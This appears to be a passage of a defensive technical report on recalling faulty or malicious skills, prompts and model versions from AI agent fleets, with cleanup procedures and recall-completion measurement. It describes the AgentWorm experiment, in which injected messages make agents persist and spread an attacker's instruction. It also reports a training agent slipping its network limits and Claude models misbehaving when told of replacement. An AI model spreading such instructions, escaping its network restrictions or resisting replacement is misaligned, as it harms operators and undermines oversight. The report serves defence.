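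The formula assumes that each infected skill produces copies for one round and then disappears. If infected skills stay in the library and agents keep retrieving them, the infection can continue even when *ρ* is below 1. The operator therefore has to delete the infected skills it finds as well as slow the copying.

The formula also gives poor forecasts. The researchers estimated *ρ* for each model from its first round and compared the estimate with the actual growth in the share of infected tasks.

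| Model | Predicted *ρ* | Actual growth factor per round | Result after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.33 | 1.15 | Doubled |
| Gemma4 | 4.44 | 1.04 | Grew slightly |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.98 | About level |
| GPT-OSS | 1.30 | 0.87 | Halved |
| MiniMax | 1.78 | 0.50 | Died out |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.51 | 0.46 | Died out |

It predicted growth for all six models, but only two showed it. The researchers had measured how often agents would retrieve each infected skill if it were the only one in the library, but skills actually compete for the few places in each search result.

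The formula is more useful for choosing a defence, because reducing any one of the three factors to zero stops the spread. Wu and colleagues tested a short warning in the system prompt that lowers *c*, and it cut the share of infected tasks to 6.7% at most. But its effect depends on the model obeying it and on the attack resembling the one it describes. They also propose a quarantine in which agents can't retrieve any agent-written skill until a reviewer has signed it. That reduces *q* to zero for every unsigned skill, whatever the model does. It also delays agents' reuse of their own new tools, but that is a small drawback during a recall, and a company could switch on the quarantine only then.

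### Spread from agent to agent

So far, the evidence that malicious instructions can spread through messages between agents comes from laboratory tests. Matsuoka reviews AgentWorm, an experiment on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. A single message led an agent to write the attacker's instruction into its startup file, carry it out after a restart and send it to other agents. The full sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and in 82% when it started from a malicious skill. The instruction survived five restarts in all 90 persistence tests.

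When the harmful command was blocked, agents did no damage themselves but still passed the instruction on, perhaps to an agent with more access. Warnings in the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best. Running agents in a sandbox, where they couldn't change their startup files, reduced it to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations in the study's survey had the sandbox on.

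Testing each group of agents separately can wrongly suggest that an infection will die out. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented numbers, of a company that has some networked agents and some more isolated ones. Before anyone stops it, an infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But the two groups keep reinfecting each other, so the infection grows by about 9% per generation.

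In general, if two groups have internal rates *a* and *d*, both below 1, and cross-infection rates *b* and *c*, the infection grows when *bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). Here *bc* is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14, so the infection grows. An operator who can't isolate every agent can still end the growth by temporarily stopping one group from writing to the other, which makes *bc* zero.

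### Clearing a fleet in order

The order of cleanup matters because a cleaned agent can pick up the instruction again from another agent within minutes, and deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the remaining copies.

1. *Stop.* End every session that may have read the bad instruction. Suspend automatic messages between agents and the syncing of shared memory, and make shared storage read-only.
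2. *Quarantine.* Copy logs, memory stores, startup files and agent-written skills to a place that agents can't read, and record which items came from which. Then remove the suspect items from use.
3. *Filter.* Exclude revoked records at every read, including notes and decisions that agents derived from them.
4. *Rebuild.* Restore each store from a snapshot made before the instruction turned bad, then add back later records whose sources are clean.
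5. *Block reinfection.* Keep agents that nobody has cleaned from writing to shared memory or messaging the others, and check backups and machine images before anyone restores them.

The right snapshot depends on when the instruction turned bad, which can be long before the revocation. In the Paperclip case, a snapshot from 31 July would have predated the discovery but could have contained up to three weeks of notes based on the malicious guide. A snapshot from 10 July would not have contained the malicious command, but restoring it would have erased three weeks of legitimate work. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memories from records with known origins instead of restoring a whole database without inspecting it.

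An operator could instead search the existing memory and delete only what looks suspicious, which keeps more of the recent work. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes such a method but warns that it can delete useful memories and miss an attack that has poisoned many entries. Another approach traces which later steps depended on the bad entry and redoes only those. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, this saves work, but the fault sometimes returns. Selective repair suits an error such as a wrong refund limit in a few notes, but a full rebuild is safer after a concealed attack.

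A snapshot also has to cover more than the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which checkpoints of the whole system restored files that stayed changed when only the chat was rewound. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email or a payment.

The last step continues long after the others. In the example fleet, the 500 agents that lost contact come back over 14 days, each with its old notes and startup files. If one of them can write to the shared memory as soon as it reconnects, it may put the instruction back into a store the operator cleaned a week earlier. The operator should rebuild a returning agent's memory before restoring its write access.

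### Deleting records or keeping them

The quarantine in step 2 preserves material that a company might prefer to delete. Deletion works even if a filter fails and leaves nothing from which an agent could rebuild the skill, but it may also destroy the only evidence of which customers received wrong refunds or which other notes came from the same source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends quarantining items and recording their descendants before deleting anything. It also warns that a rollback is complete only for the descendants that somebody has found.

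The survey proposes keeping a record of each deletion. The record would identify the incident, the item and the reason, and list which stores and descendants the operator checked, what tests the operator ran, what the operator couldn't reach and what traces remained. An auditor could then judge the cleanup without access to the dangerous text. Investigators would still need the original text if they later had to search for a phrase that nobody thought important at the time.

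Whether to delete a revoked instruction or only mark it as revoked can depend on the type of instruction. A legitimate rule that is out of date can stay in the memory store with a revocation mark, as long as every read goes through a filter, because someone may need to know what the refund limit was in March. Agents have no such use for a malicious instruction, so the company can keep one copy for its investigators, in storage that no agent has credentials for, and delete the rest. It should also set a date for destroying that copy, since the surrounding logs may contain customers' data or passwords.

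## Withdrawing a model version or a provider's system prompt

Clearing an agent's memory doesn't remove a fault in the model, or in a system prompt that the provider adds to every conversation, because the next session uses the same weights and prompt. Who can fix the fault depends on who holds the copy of the model or prompt.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the model | What agents get after the maker withdraws it |
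|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers | The maker, for everyone at once | A replacement or an error |
| A cloud partner's servers | The partner, at the maker's request or on its own schedule | The old model, until the partner acts |
| Machines of people who downloaded them | Each of those people | The old model |

In one respect, a model on its maker's servers is easier to recall than an installed skill. An agent sends the server a new request at every step, so a change there takes effect at the next step, even mid-session. But the old model's output stays in the context, and the new model may continue in the same way.

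### Pinned versions and moving aliases

A customer selects a model by putting its name in each request. A pinned name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, always refers to the same weights, while the provider can point an alias at a different version. Google offers "latest" aliases that switch with every new release, even an experimental one, after two weeks' notice by email. It advises most companies to name a specific stable model instead.

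If an old version proves faulty, the provider can point the alias at a good one, and every agent that uses the alias switches without its operator doing anything. Agents pinned to the bad version stay on it until the operator changes the model name or the provider shuts that version down. Pinning does, however, protect agents from a faulty new release, which the alias would spread.

When a provider shuts down a pinned model version, it can return an error, which stops the agents that use that version. Or it can answer with another model, which keeps the agents working but breaks the promise that led customers to pin the version. OpenAI and Anthropic return errors for retired models.

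An undated model name can be shut down along with the dated version behind it instead of moving to a newer version. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated version was shut down. It won't, because OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

An operator can get most of the benefit of both methods by keeping its own alias. Its agents request "refunds-model" from a company gateway, where one setting maps that name to a pinned version. Staff can then move the whole fleet to another version by changing that setting, and a provider's new release can't switch the fleet without their knowledge.

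### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of the release and withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Staff monitored use of the update for two days and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce these behaviours, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

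The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday. The bad version was therefore in general use for about four days, and OpenAI took half of that time to discover the problem.

The prompt change was a sensible first step, since it needed no new weights and came at least a day before the rollback finished. OpenAI says the change mitigated much of the harm but gives no measurement. A model may not follow an instruction that conflicts with its training, so such a patch can only be a temporary fix.

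OpenAI's tests missed the fault because none of them measured flattery. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. One likely cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. For the same reason, ratings would have been a poor way to detect the fault after release. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so users who noticed odd behaviour had no obvious explanation for it.

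OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would let behavioural faults block a release. It was able to recover in April because the previous version was still ready to run.

### Grok's system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. Its two best-known failures of 2025 came from its instructions, which xAI could edit without retraining anything.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI explained the change more than a day later. Its statement, as quoted in 404 Media's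 *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), gave the time of the change but not of the repair, so the exact duration isn't public.

An employee had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. The company had already blamed an unapproved change for a similar episode in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). This time it promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, The Decoder (2025) reported.

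The next failure came less than eight weeks later and lasted 16 hours. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to related code restored instructions that xAI had already retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI identified as the cause. They instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok echoed extremists' posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

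xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. By xAI's account, the update stayed live until the company disabled the chatbot, which would have been around 3 p.m. Putting back the previous evening's configuration, or switching Grok off at once, would have required no diagnosis. The release late at night probably added several more hours.

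In the July case, xAI had stopped using the lines but left them where an update could load them again. A company that needs old prompts for its records can avoid this risk by keeping them in an archive that the live service can't read. Publishing the current prompt also helps outsiders spot a change, provided the published file contains everything the model receives.

Customers' own system prompts can be harder to withdraw than a provider's. Until 30 November 2026, OpenAI let customers store a prompt on its servers and refer to it from many programs, so one edit could correct the prompt in all of them. It has since told customers to move the text into their own code. A company that pasted a prompt into twelve programs must now find and update twelve copies.

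### How fast a laboratory can stop a model

A halt only has to stop output, so it can be much faster than a rollback. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, including agent training, agent evaluation and data processing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates research from internal use by staff and external use by customers. The 35-second figure applies to research. OpenAI doesn't extend it to ChatGPT or to agents that customers run on its models, so an operator shouldn't assume its own fleet would stop that quickly.

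The mechanism resembles a very short lease. The servers that run the models check whether each job still has permission, so a halt works even if the researcher's program has no stop function. The servers briefly reuse each answer instead of checking again, which causes the 35-second delay, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The system fails closed, so frontier models in research stop producing output if Control Room itself goes down.

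On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. If the reviewer had decided immediately and Control Room had carried out the order, the job would have ended within 19 minutes. 日本時事新聞 doesn't report how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding what to do. If most of it was, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

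Failing closed is cheaper in research, where an outage costs only training time, than in a service that hospitals and payment companies depend on.

### What retirement shows about the cost of replacement

Providers regularly withdraw models that aren't faulty, and their notice periods are a rough guide to how long customers need to switch. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, but it can move faster for safety or legal reasons. Its list of shutdowns doesn't always match this policy. The list shows three months' notice for versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to their shutdown on 14 January 2027.

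*Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a model. An older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, promised six months, and Anthropic gave about that much for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Its notices in 2026 have all run for 60 to 62 days. Under its rules as of May 2026, Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new users a month before that date. Such a block would also be useful in a recall, because it stops a fleet from growing while existing customers switch to another version.

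Cloud companies that host another company's models set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude models that Google manages. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives its customers 14 days' notice. Microsoft's cloud began upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, according to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, while OpenAI will serve versions of GPT-4o to its own API customers until January 2027. In an emergency, an operator has to ask each host whether it has withdrawn the model, because it can't infer this from the maker's announcement.

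Withdrawing a model also means warning the customers of services built on it. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the office automation tool Make, told users that any workflow naming Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Someone who built such a workflow a year earlier may not remember which model it uses.

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many people complained that they had lost a familiar personality or a way of working, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model permanently on 13 February, with limited access for enterprise customers until 3 April, as AI CERTs reports. Gend's *OpenAI Retires Older GPT Models* noted that the February change did not affect programs that used GPT-4o through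 the API, although VentureBeat had reported that OpenAI would remove one chat version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API that month with about three months' notice.

OpenAI said in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how much some people depended on it, because free users couldn't choose it. The complaints are also weak evidence of how many people would have struggled with the change. The episode shows that a company can reverse a withdrawal in days if it keeps the old model ready, and that users may demand a model back even when its replacement does better on tests.

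Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires and hopes to make past models publicly available again. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences. Its reasons include the loss to users and researchers when a model is retired, possible harm to the models, and safety, since some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they learned that another model would replace them. With the weights preserved, Anthropic can investigate a fault years later or restore an old version, but customers can't do either without its help.

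### Weights that people have downloaded

After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said the company couldn't have done the same with an open-source model. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without contacting the maker, which usually has no list of people to warn.

The copies also change. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples and alters its weights slightly. Quantising stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Merging combines models, in the simplest case by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

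*w*(merged) = ½ *w*(A) + ½ *w*(B).

If model A has a hidden fault, the merged model may keep it, lose it or show it only sometimes, and nobody can tell which from the formula. A blocklist of hashes misses all of these altered copies.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images, remained available after its publisher withdrew it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links behind the model's training data, included more than a thousand confirmed links to images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, deleted its page there without giving a reason. Other users already had the weights, and a copy went up on the same site under another account.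 Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address got an error until somebody edited the one line containing the address.

A host can still delist the model but leave a page that explains the fault and names a replacement. It can also refuse new uploads that match the hashes of the bad files, which blocks unaltered copies. Hugging Face lets uploaders state which model theirs came from and displays the results as a family tree, so it could put a warning on the page of every model descended from the bad one. This would miss models whose uploaders left the field blank. Light fine-tuning changes the weights so little that an investigator can often recognise a descendant by comparing its weights with the original's, but somebody has to choose which models to compare.

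Testing for the fault itself makes more sense for a merged or heavily altered model. If the original model leaks passwords when its input contains a certain phrase, the maker can publish a safe version of the test for operators to run on their own models.

An employer has much more control over its own machines, where it can search for weight files and stop its host programs from loading them. Other operators decide for themselves whether to do the same. If 500 of the 10,000 agents in the example fleet ran on downloaded weights and their operators ignored the warning, those agents would add 12,000 agent-hours of exposure every day indefinitely.

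### Keeping a tested fallback

Even if an operator can switch models in a minute, its agents may not work properly afterwards. Some failures are obvious. For example, Anthropic has removed three settings that control how varied a model's answers are, including *temperature*, from the newest version of its API, and a program that still sends one gets an error.

Changes in how a model responds to instructions are harder to spot. Developers often write forceful prompts because an older model did not follow milder ones. Anthropic has warned that its later models respond more strongly to system prompts, so a line such as "you MUST use this tool" can make them use the tool too often. A change of model can also affect how an agent responds to skill descriptions, so that it loads the refund skill for every complaint or never loads it at all.

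Customers who fine-tuned a model have fewer options when the provider withdraws it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, and after 6 January 2027 its remaining self-serve customers can't create new ones. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will have to get the same behaviour from a prompt or move to another provider.

To prepare for a sudden withdrawal, an operator can do the following:

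1. Collect a few hundred real tasks with known correct results, including some in which the agent should refuse or ask a person. Cover every important skill.
2. Run them regularly on both the current model and a fallback, and compare the results, speed and cost, as OpenAI advises before any migration.
3. Store the model name, system prompt, skill versions and settings together as one release. A rollback that restores the old model but leaves the new prompt creates a combination nobody has tested.
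4. Send a small share of live work to the fallback, which also confirms that its account, permissions and usage limits are sufficient.
5. Check when the fallback itself will retire. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program can raise the alarm months ahead.

Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key, which helps find the forgotten program that still names an old version.

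Suppose the fleet handles 200,000 tasks a day and its model develops a fault. Adapting the prompts to a new model takes three days. Until then, the new model would fail 5% more tasks than the old one did, while a tested fallback would fail 1% more. Each failed task costs $2 to redo. The table compares the cost of those three days for a serious fault that does $100,000 of damage a day and a mild one that does $10,000.

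| What the operator does | Serious fault | Mild fault |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the faulty model while it adapts the prompts | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Switches at once to the untested model | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Switches at once to the tested fallback | $12,000 | $12,000 |

If the operator has no fallback, it should switch immediately when the fault is serious and wait when it is mild. If it has one, it should switch to the fallback in both cases, and it can then introduce the permanent replacement in stages. The invented figures leave out rare disasters, such as an untested model deleting records the old one would have kept. An operator worried about this can let the new model read and draft for the first few days while people approve payments and deletions.

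The fallback model also has to be free of the fault. An earlier version from the same maker will probably need the fewest changes to prompts, but it may have learned the same fault from the same training data. Another company's model is less likely to have the fault but takes more work to keep ready, which is probably worthwhile for a fleet that can't stop.

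## Repairing damage and checking that a recall is complete

Stopping a bad instruction prevents new damage but doesn't repair damage already done. A thief can still log in with a password the agent gave away, and an account the agent opened for a stranger still works. The operator has to repair these effects one by one, then check whether the recall reached every agent.

### The order of repair

1. *Keep the logs.* Before anyone wipes a machine, copy the records of the agent, the machine, the network and the outside services to storage that no agent can change.
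2. *Replace secrets.* From a clean machine, replace every password and key the agent could reach.
3. *Trace and undo.* List what the agent did while it followed the instruction, and reverse what can be reversed.
4. *Tell people.* Warn everyone who may have lost data or money, or acted on a false message.

The logs come first because cleaning destroys them and the other repairs depend on them. The Paperclip malware fetched its program from one web address and sent the stolen data to another, so a request to the second address in a company's network log is strong evidence of theft. Zenity Labs advises operators to treat both the agent and its machine as compromised if the malware ran, and to replace credentials whenever they can't rule that out. One variant deleted its program after a minute but left its start time in a file in the project folder, which is lost if someone deletes the folder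 first. The malware wrote that file before downloading the program that stole the data, so the file shows only that the malware started.

Copying logs shouldn't delay blocking the agent's accounts, which takes minutes and doesn't erase anything.

Staff have to replace passwords and other secrets on a clean machine, because malware on the old one could read the new secrets too. The list of secrets to replace should include every one the agent could reach, whether or not the agent used it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the Paperclip malware checked 127 locations, including cloud keys, deployment settings and the history of database commands, where people sometimes type passwords. For each secret, staff create a new one, move the legitimate programs to it, cancel the old one, and then try the old one to confirm that the service refuses it. If the secret gives access to payments, they should cancel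 it first and accept the outage. They also need to look for accounts and keys that the thief created using the old secret, since these keep working after it is replaced.

If 200 affected machines each hold 15 secrets and each replacement takes ten minutes, replacing them all takes 500 hours of work, or 50 hours for ten people working without a break. A company that wants to finish in a day needs software that replaces most secrets automatically and a list of which ones to replace first.

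| What the agent left behind | Where to find it | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files | Version history and backups | Reverse each change | Decisions people based on the wrong version |
| Sent messages | The mail or chat server's log | Send a correction | Recipients who acted on the first message |
| New accounts and permissions | Each service's audit log | Delete them and check what they did | Data that somebody copied out |
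| Payments | The bank's or payment company's records | Cancel them or ask for the money back | Money the recipient has moved on |

The outside services' records are better evidence than the agent's own account, because a model can leave out steps when it summarises its work and malware can edit files on the machine. Reversing actions one at a time also lets staff decide which ones to reverse. Of 400 refunds issued under the wrong $500 rule, staff might have approved 300 anyway, and taking back the other 100 could lose customer goodwill worth more than the money recovered.

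Affected customers need to know what happened, which of their data the agent could reach, and what to do. EU data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authorities, so the first notice usually has to go out before the investigation ends.

### What website owners did after Heartbleed

The best measurements of incomplete repair come from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt connections. OpenSSL's developers disclosed the flaw on 7 April 2014 and released a fix the same day. OpenSSL let a visitor's computer send a short message for the server to repeat. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include the site's secret key. OpenSSL did not log these requests, so site owners couldn't tell whether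 anyone had taken the key. Each affected owner therefore had to install the fix, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the million most popular websites from 9 April. Of the sites still vulnerable that day, 73% fixed the flaw within a month, but only 10.1% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 19% revoked the old certificate, and 14% reused the old key, which made the replacement useless. Fewer than 2% of the vulnerable sites therefore fixed the flaw, replaced the certificate and revoked the old one.

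These were the slower sites, because the most diligent owners had acted in the two days before the first scan. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, also included servers that had been vulnerable but were already fixed. It found 107,712 exposed certificates among the top million sites, and owners had replaced 26.7% of them by 30 April. It separately identified 36,781 replacements that Heartbleed had probably prompted. For 60% of these, the owner had not revoked the old certificate, and for 4.1%, the new certificate used the old key. These results are better than the first study's, but most owners still did nothing more after installing the fix.

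Without revocation, some of the old certificates would have remained valid until 2020. Revocation was slow because people were slow to act. Zhang and colleagues found that 95% of certificate authorities' revocation lists were less than a day old, so the authorities could have added new entries daily. But the number of sites revoking certificates dropped on each of the three weekends after the disclosure.

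Some authorities also let owners reuse compromised keys. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* describes an authority that revoked a certificate because its key was compromised, then signed a new certificate for the same key. An automatic check against revoked keys would have prevented this. A company's password system can likewise refuse any secret that staff have already cancelled.

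Direct warnings helped even when they came late. Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable servers, using contact addresses from public network records. They sent the emails in two waves so they could compare notified operators with those not yet notified. The notified operators fixed their servers at a 47% higher rate than the others. A company with no customer list can still look for someone to warn, and a second notice weeks later may be worth sending.

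### Defining completion

A single completion rate would have hidden most of what went wrong after Heartbleed. An operator needs separate rates for agents that have stopped using the skill, memories it has cleared and secrets it has replaced. Each rate has the same form:

completion = copies confirmed done ÷ (all known copies − copies confirmed gone).

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, uses a similar formula for vehicle recalls, which it sets out in *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). It adds up the vehicles that the maker has repaired, those found on inspection to need no repair, and those returned to the maker's stock. It then divides that total by the number of vehicles recalled, excluding those exported, scrapped, stolen or unavailable for other legitimate reasons.

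Subtracting scrapped cars from a recall's denominator is reasonable, but subtracting agents that have merely gone silent is dangerous. In the example fleet of 10,000 agents, the 9,500 connected agents stop within four hours of the revocation. If the operator keeps the 500 silent agents in the denominator, completion is 95%. If it drops them as unreachable, completion is 100%, even though those 500 go on to cause most of the exposure after the revocation. The operator should remove an agent from the denominator only when somebody has confirmed that its machine no longer exists or that nothing can run there.

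A default setting can make software count a missing response as a success. The scanner that Durumeric and colleagues used for Heartbleed had "not vulnerable" as its default result, so it counted a server that failed to answer in time as safe. They estimated that it wrongly cleared between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers, so for the notification experiment they counted a server as fixed only after several clean results. A recall dashboard should list each agent as "done", "not done" or "unknown", and every agent should start as "unknown".

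The denominator also omits copies that nobody has found. Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose a search of disks finds 800 copies, a search of network logs finds 600, and 480 appear in both. The disk search found 80% of the copies in the logs, so it probably found about 80% of all copies, which puts the total at about 1,000. The two searches together found 920, so about 80 are still missing. This estimate is too low if copies missed by one search are more likely to be missed by the other, as those on a laptop switched off for a month might be.

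### Vehicles with known owners

Carmakers have a register of owners, which the publisher of a skill lacks. They must notify owners by post within 60 days of reporting a defect and offer a free repair. They then report their progress to the regulator, NHTSA, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. Even so, according to an earlier NHTSA report, owners and dealers had completed only 60% of the repairs on cars and light trucks recalled between 2014 and 2018 by the fifth quarter of reporting.

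NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025, and their completion rates range from 0% to 100%. The regulator warns against using these rates to compare manufacturers, since parts shortages delay some repairs. It also notes that recalls do not "end" or "expire", so an owner can still get the repair years later.

Averaging repair rates can also mislead, because it gives small recalls the same weight as large ones. Fiat Chrysler repaired all of roughly 700 vehicles in one 2020 recall and 86% of roughly 3,000 in another. The average of the two rates is 93%, but Fiat Chrysler repaired only 89% of the vehicles. An operator that averages its departments' rates can overstate its progress in the same way if its largest department is the slowest. NHTSA can't verify manufacturers' counts, which is a good reason for someone outside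 the recall team to check an operator's figures.

Over-the-air updates can fix recalled cars without a trip to the garage. Waymo updates its driverless taxis this way, and it controls the whole fleet. After two of its cars hit the same improperly towed pickup truck in Phoenix in December 2023, it updated the fleet between 20 December and 12 January. It filed the formal recall, covering 444 vehicles, in February, after the updates were complete.

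In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the change as an over-the-air software update. The following April the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

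Full control of a fleet doesn't guarantee a good repair either, because a recall can reach 100% completion with a repair that doesn't work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo told it that software updates were in place.

### Log4j, which nobody registers

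Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to write their logs. In December 2021 its developers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log specially written text. Log4j has no register of users, so the best available measure of how completely the flawed versions have been replaced is the share of downloads that still contain the flaw. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main public catalogue of Java components, provides this figure.

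The share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable was above 99% at disclosure. By January 2022 it had dropped to nearly half, according to IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. Progress then slowed. The share was 13% in October 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024) and still about 13% for 2025, or roughly 40 million downloads (Sonatype, *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, 2025). The latest figure is 10.3%, or 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads (Woollacott, *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*, 2026). For 2026 as a whole, the share is nearly 12%.

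These percentages measure downloads, not how many running programs are vulnerable. A server that rebuilds a program every night may download the same old version 365 times a year, while a program that someone installed in 2020 and never rebuilt doesn't appear. The percentages show that people are still downloading the flawed versions five years after a famous warning, even though fixed ones are free. Sonatype attributes this partly to developers who never revisit a component once it works, and partly to components that arrive inside other components, so nobody feels responsible for them. In 2025 the flawed versions' share of downloads ranged from 8% to 29% among the ten countries with the most developers.

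A skill that arrives inside a plugin has the same problem. A registry has to stop serving the bad version or have the host program block it, because publishing a repaired version and waiting isn't enough.

### From a sent update to an applied one

A publisher that counts only the updates it has sent knows little about whether its recall is complete. After an update is sent, the machine has to receive it, the host program has to install it, a new session has to load it, and the agent has to stop acting on its old notes. If 98% of the agents that reach each step complete it, only about 92% complete all four. In a fleet of 10,000, nearly 800 agents may still follow the old instruction even though the publisher's records show them as updated.

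The most useful report from an agent's machine therefore gives the hash of the skill loaded in the current session and the time it was loaded. The host program should produce this report, since a model may repeat a version number it has read somewhere. The hash confirms the first three steps, but the operator has to test what the agent does to confirm the fourth.

### Testing the result

**Harmless markers** let an operator measure a recall without a real fault. Staff add an odd instruction to a test skill, such as ending each summary with the code HERON-42. After a week of use, they revoke it and search the agents' later work for the code. Because agents often reword what they store, the skill should also include an instruction whose effect survives rewording, such as listing suppliers in reverse alphabetical order. If an agent still does this a week after the revocation, the instruction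 has survived somewhere, perhaps in a note that no text search would find.

Staff need to search memory in two ways. They can look for exact phrases and addresses from the bad skill, then query each memory store with questions that the skill used to answer, such as "What refunds can I approve without asking?" The second search finds notes that express the old rule in new words, which the first search would miss.

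An operator can test behaviour directly by replaying a task that used to trigger the fault, such as a customer asking for a $400 refund. The replay runs on a copy of the agent, including its memory and files, in an isolated environment with simulated tools. The operator should repeat the task several times, because a model's responses vary. If a leftover note affects the agent one time in five, a single replay has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, while ten replays have an 89% chance. The test should also include an ordinary $20 refund, to check that the agent hasn't started refusing every request.

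All these tests take time, so a large fleet usually has to test a random sample. If a share *p* of agents still follows the bad instruction, the chance that *n* random agents all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 300 agents fails, the limit *p* is just under 1%, which could still mean about 99 agents in the example fleet. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 agents with no failures, and no practical sample will find the last one or two. To deal with those, the operator needs to test every machine or add a block in the services that the agents use.

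The calculation assumes that every agent had the same chance of selection, that agents fail independently, and that the test always detects the fault. Each assumption is easy to break:

- A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of the 500 silent agents. If staff replace those 15 with agents that respond, the result applies only to the connected part of the fleet. They should count each silent agent as a failure until somebody has examined it.
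- If the 300 agents run from 30 machine images, and all agents on an image pass or fail together, the sample is closer to 30 than 300. The limit rises to about 10%.
- If the test detects the fault only 80% of the time, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

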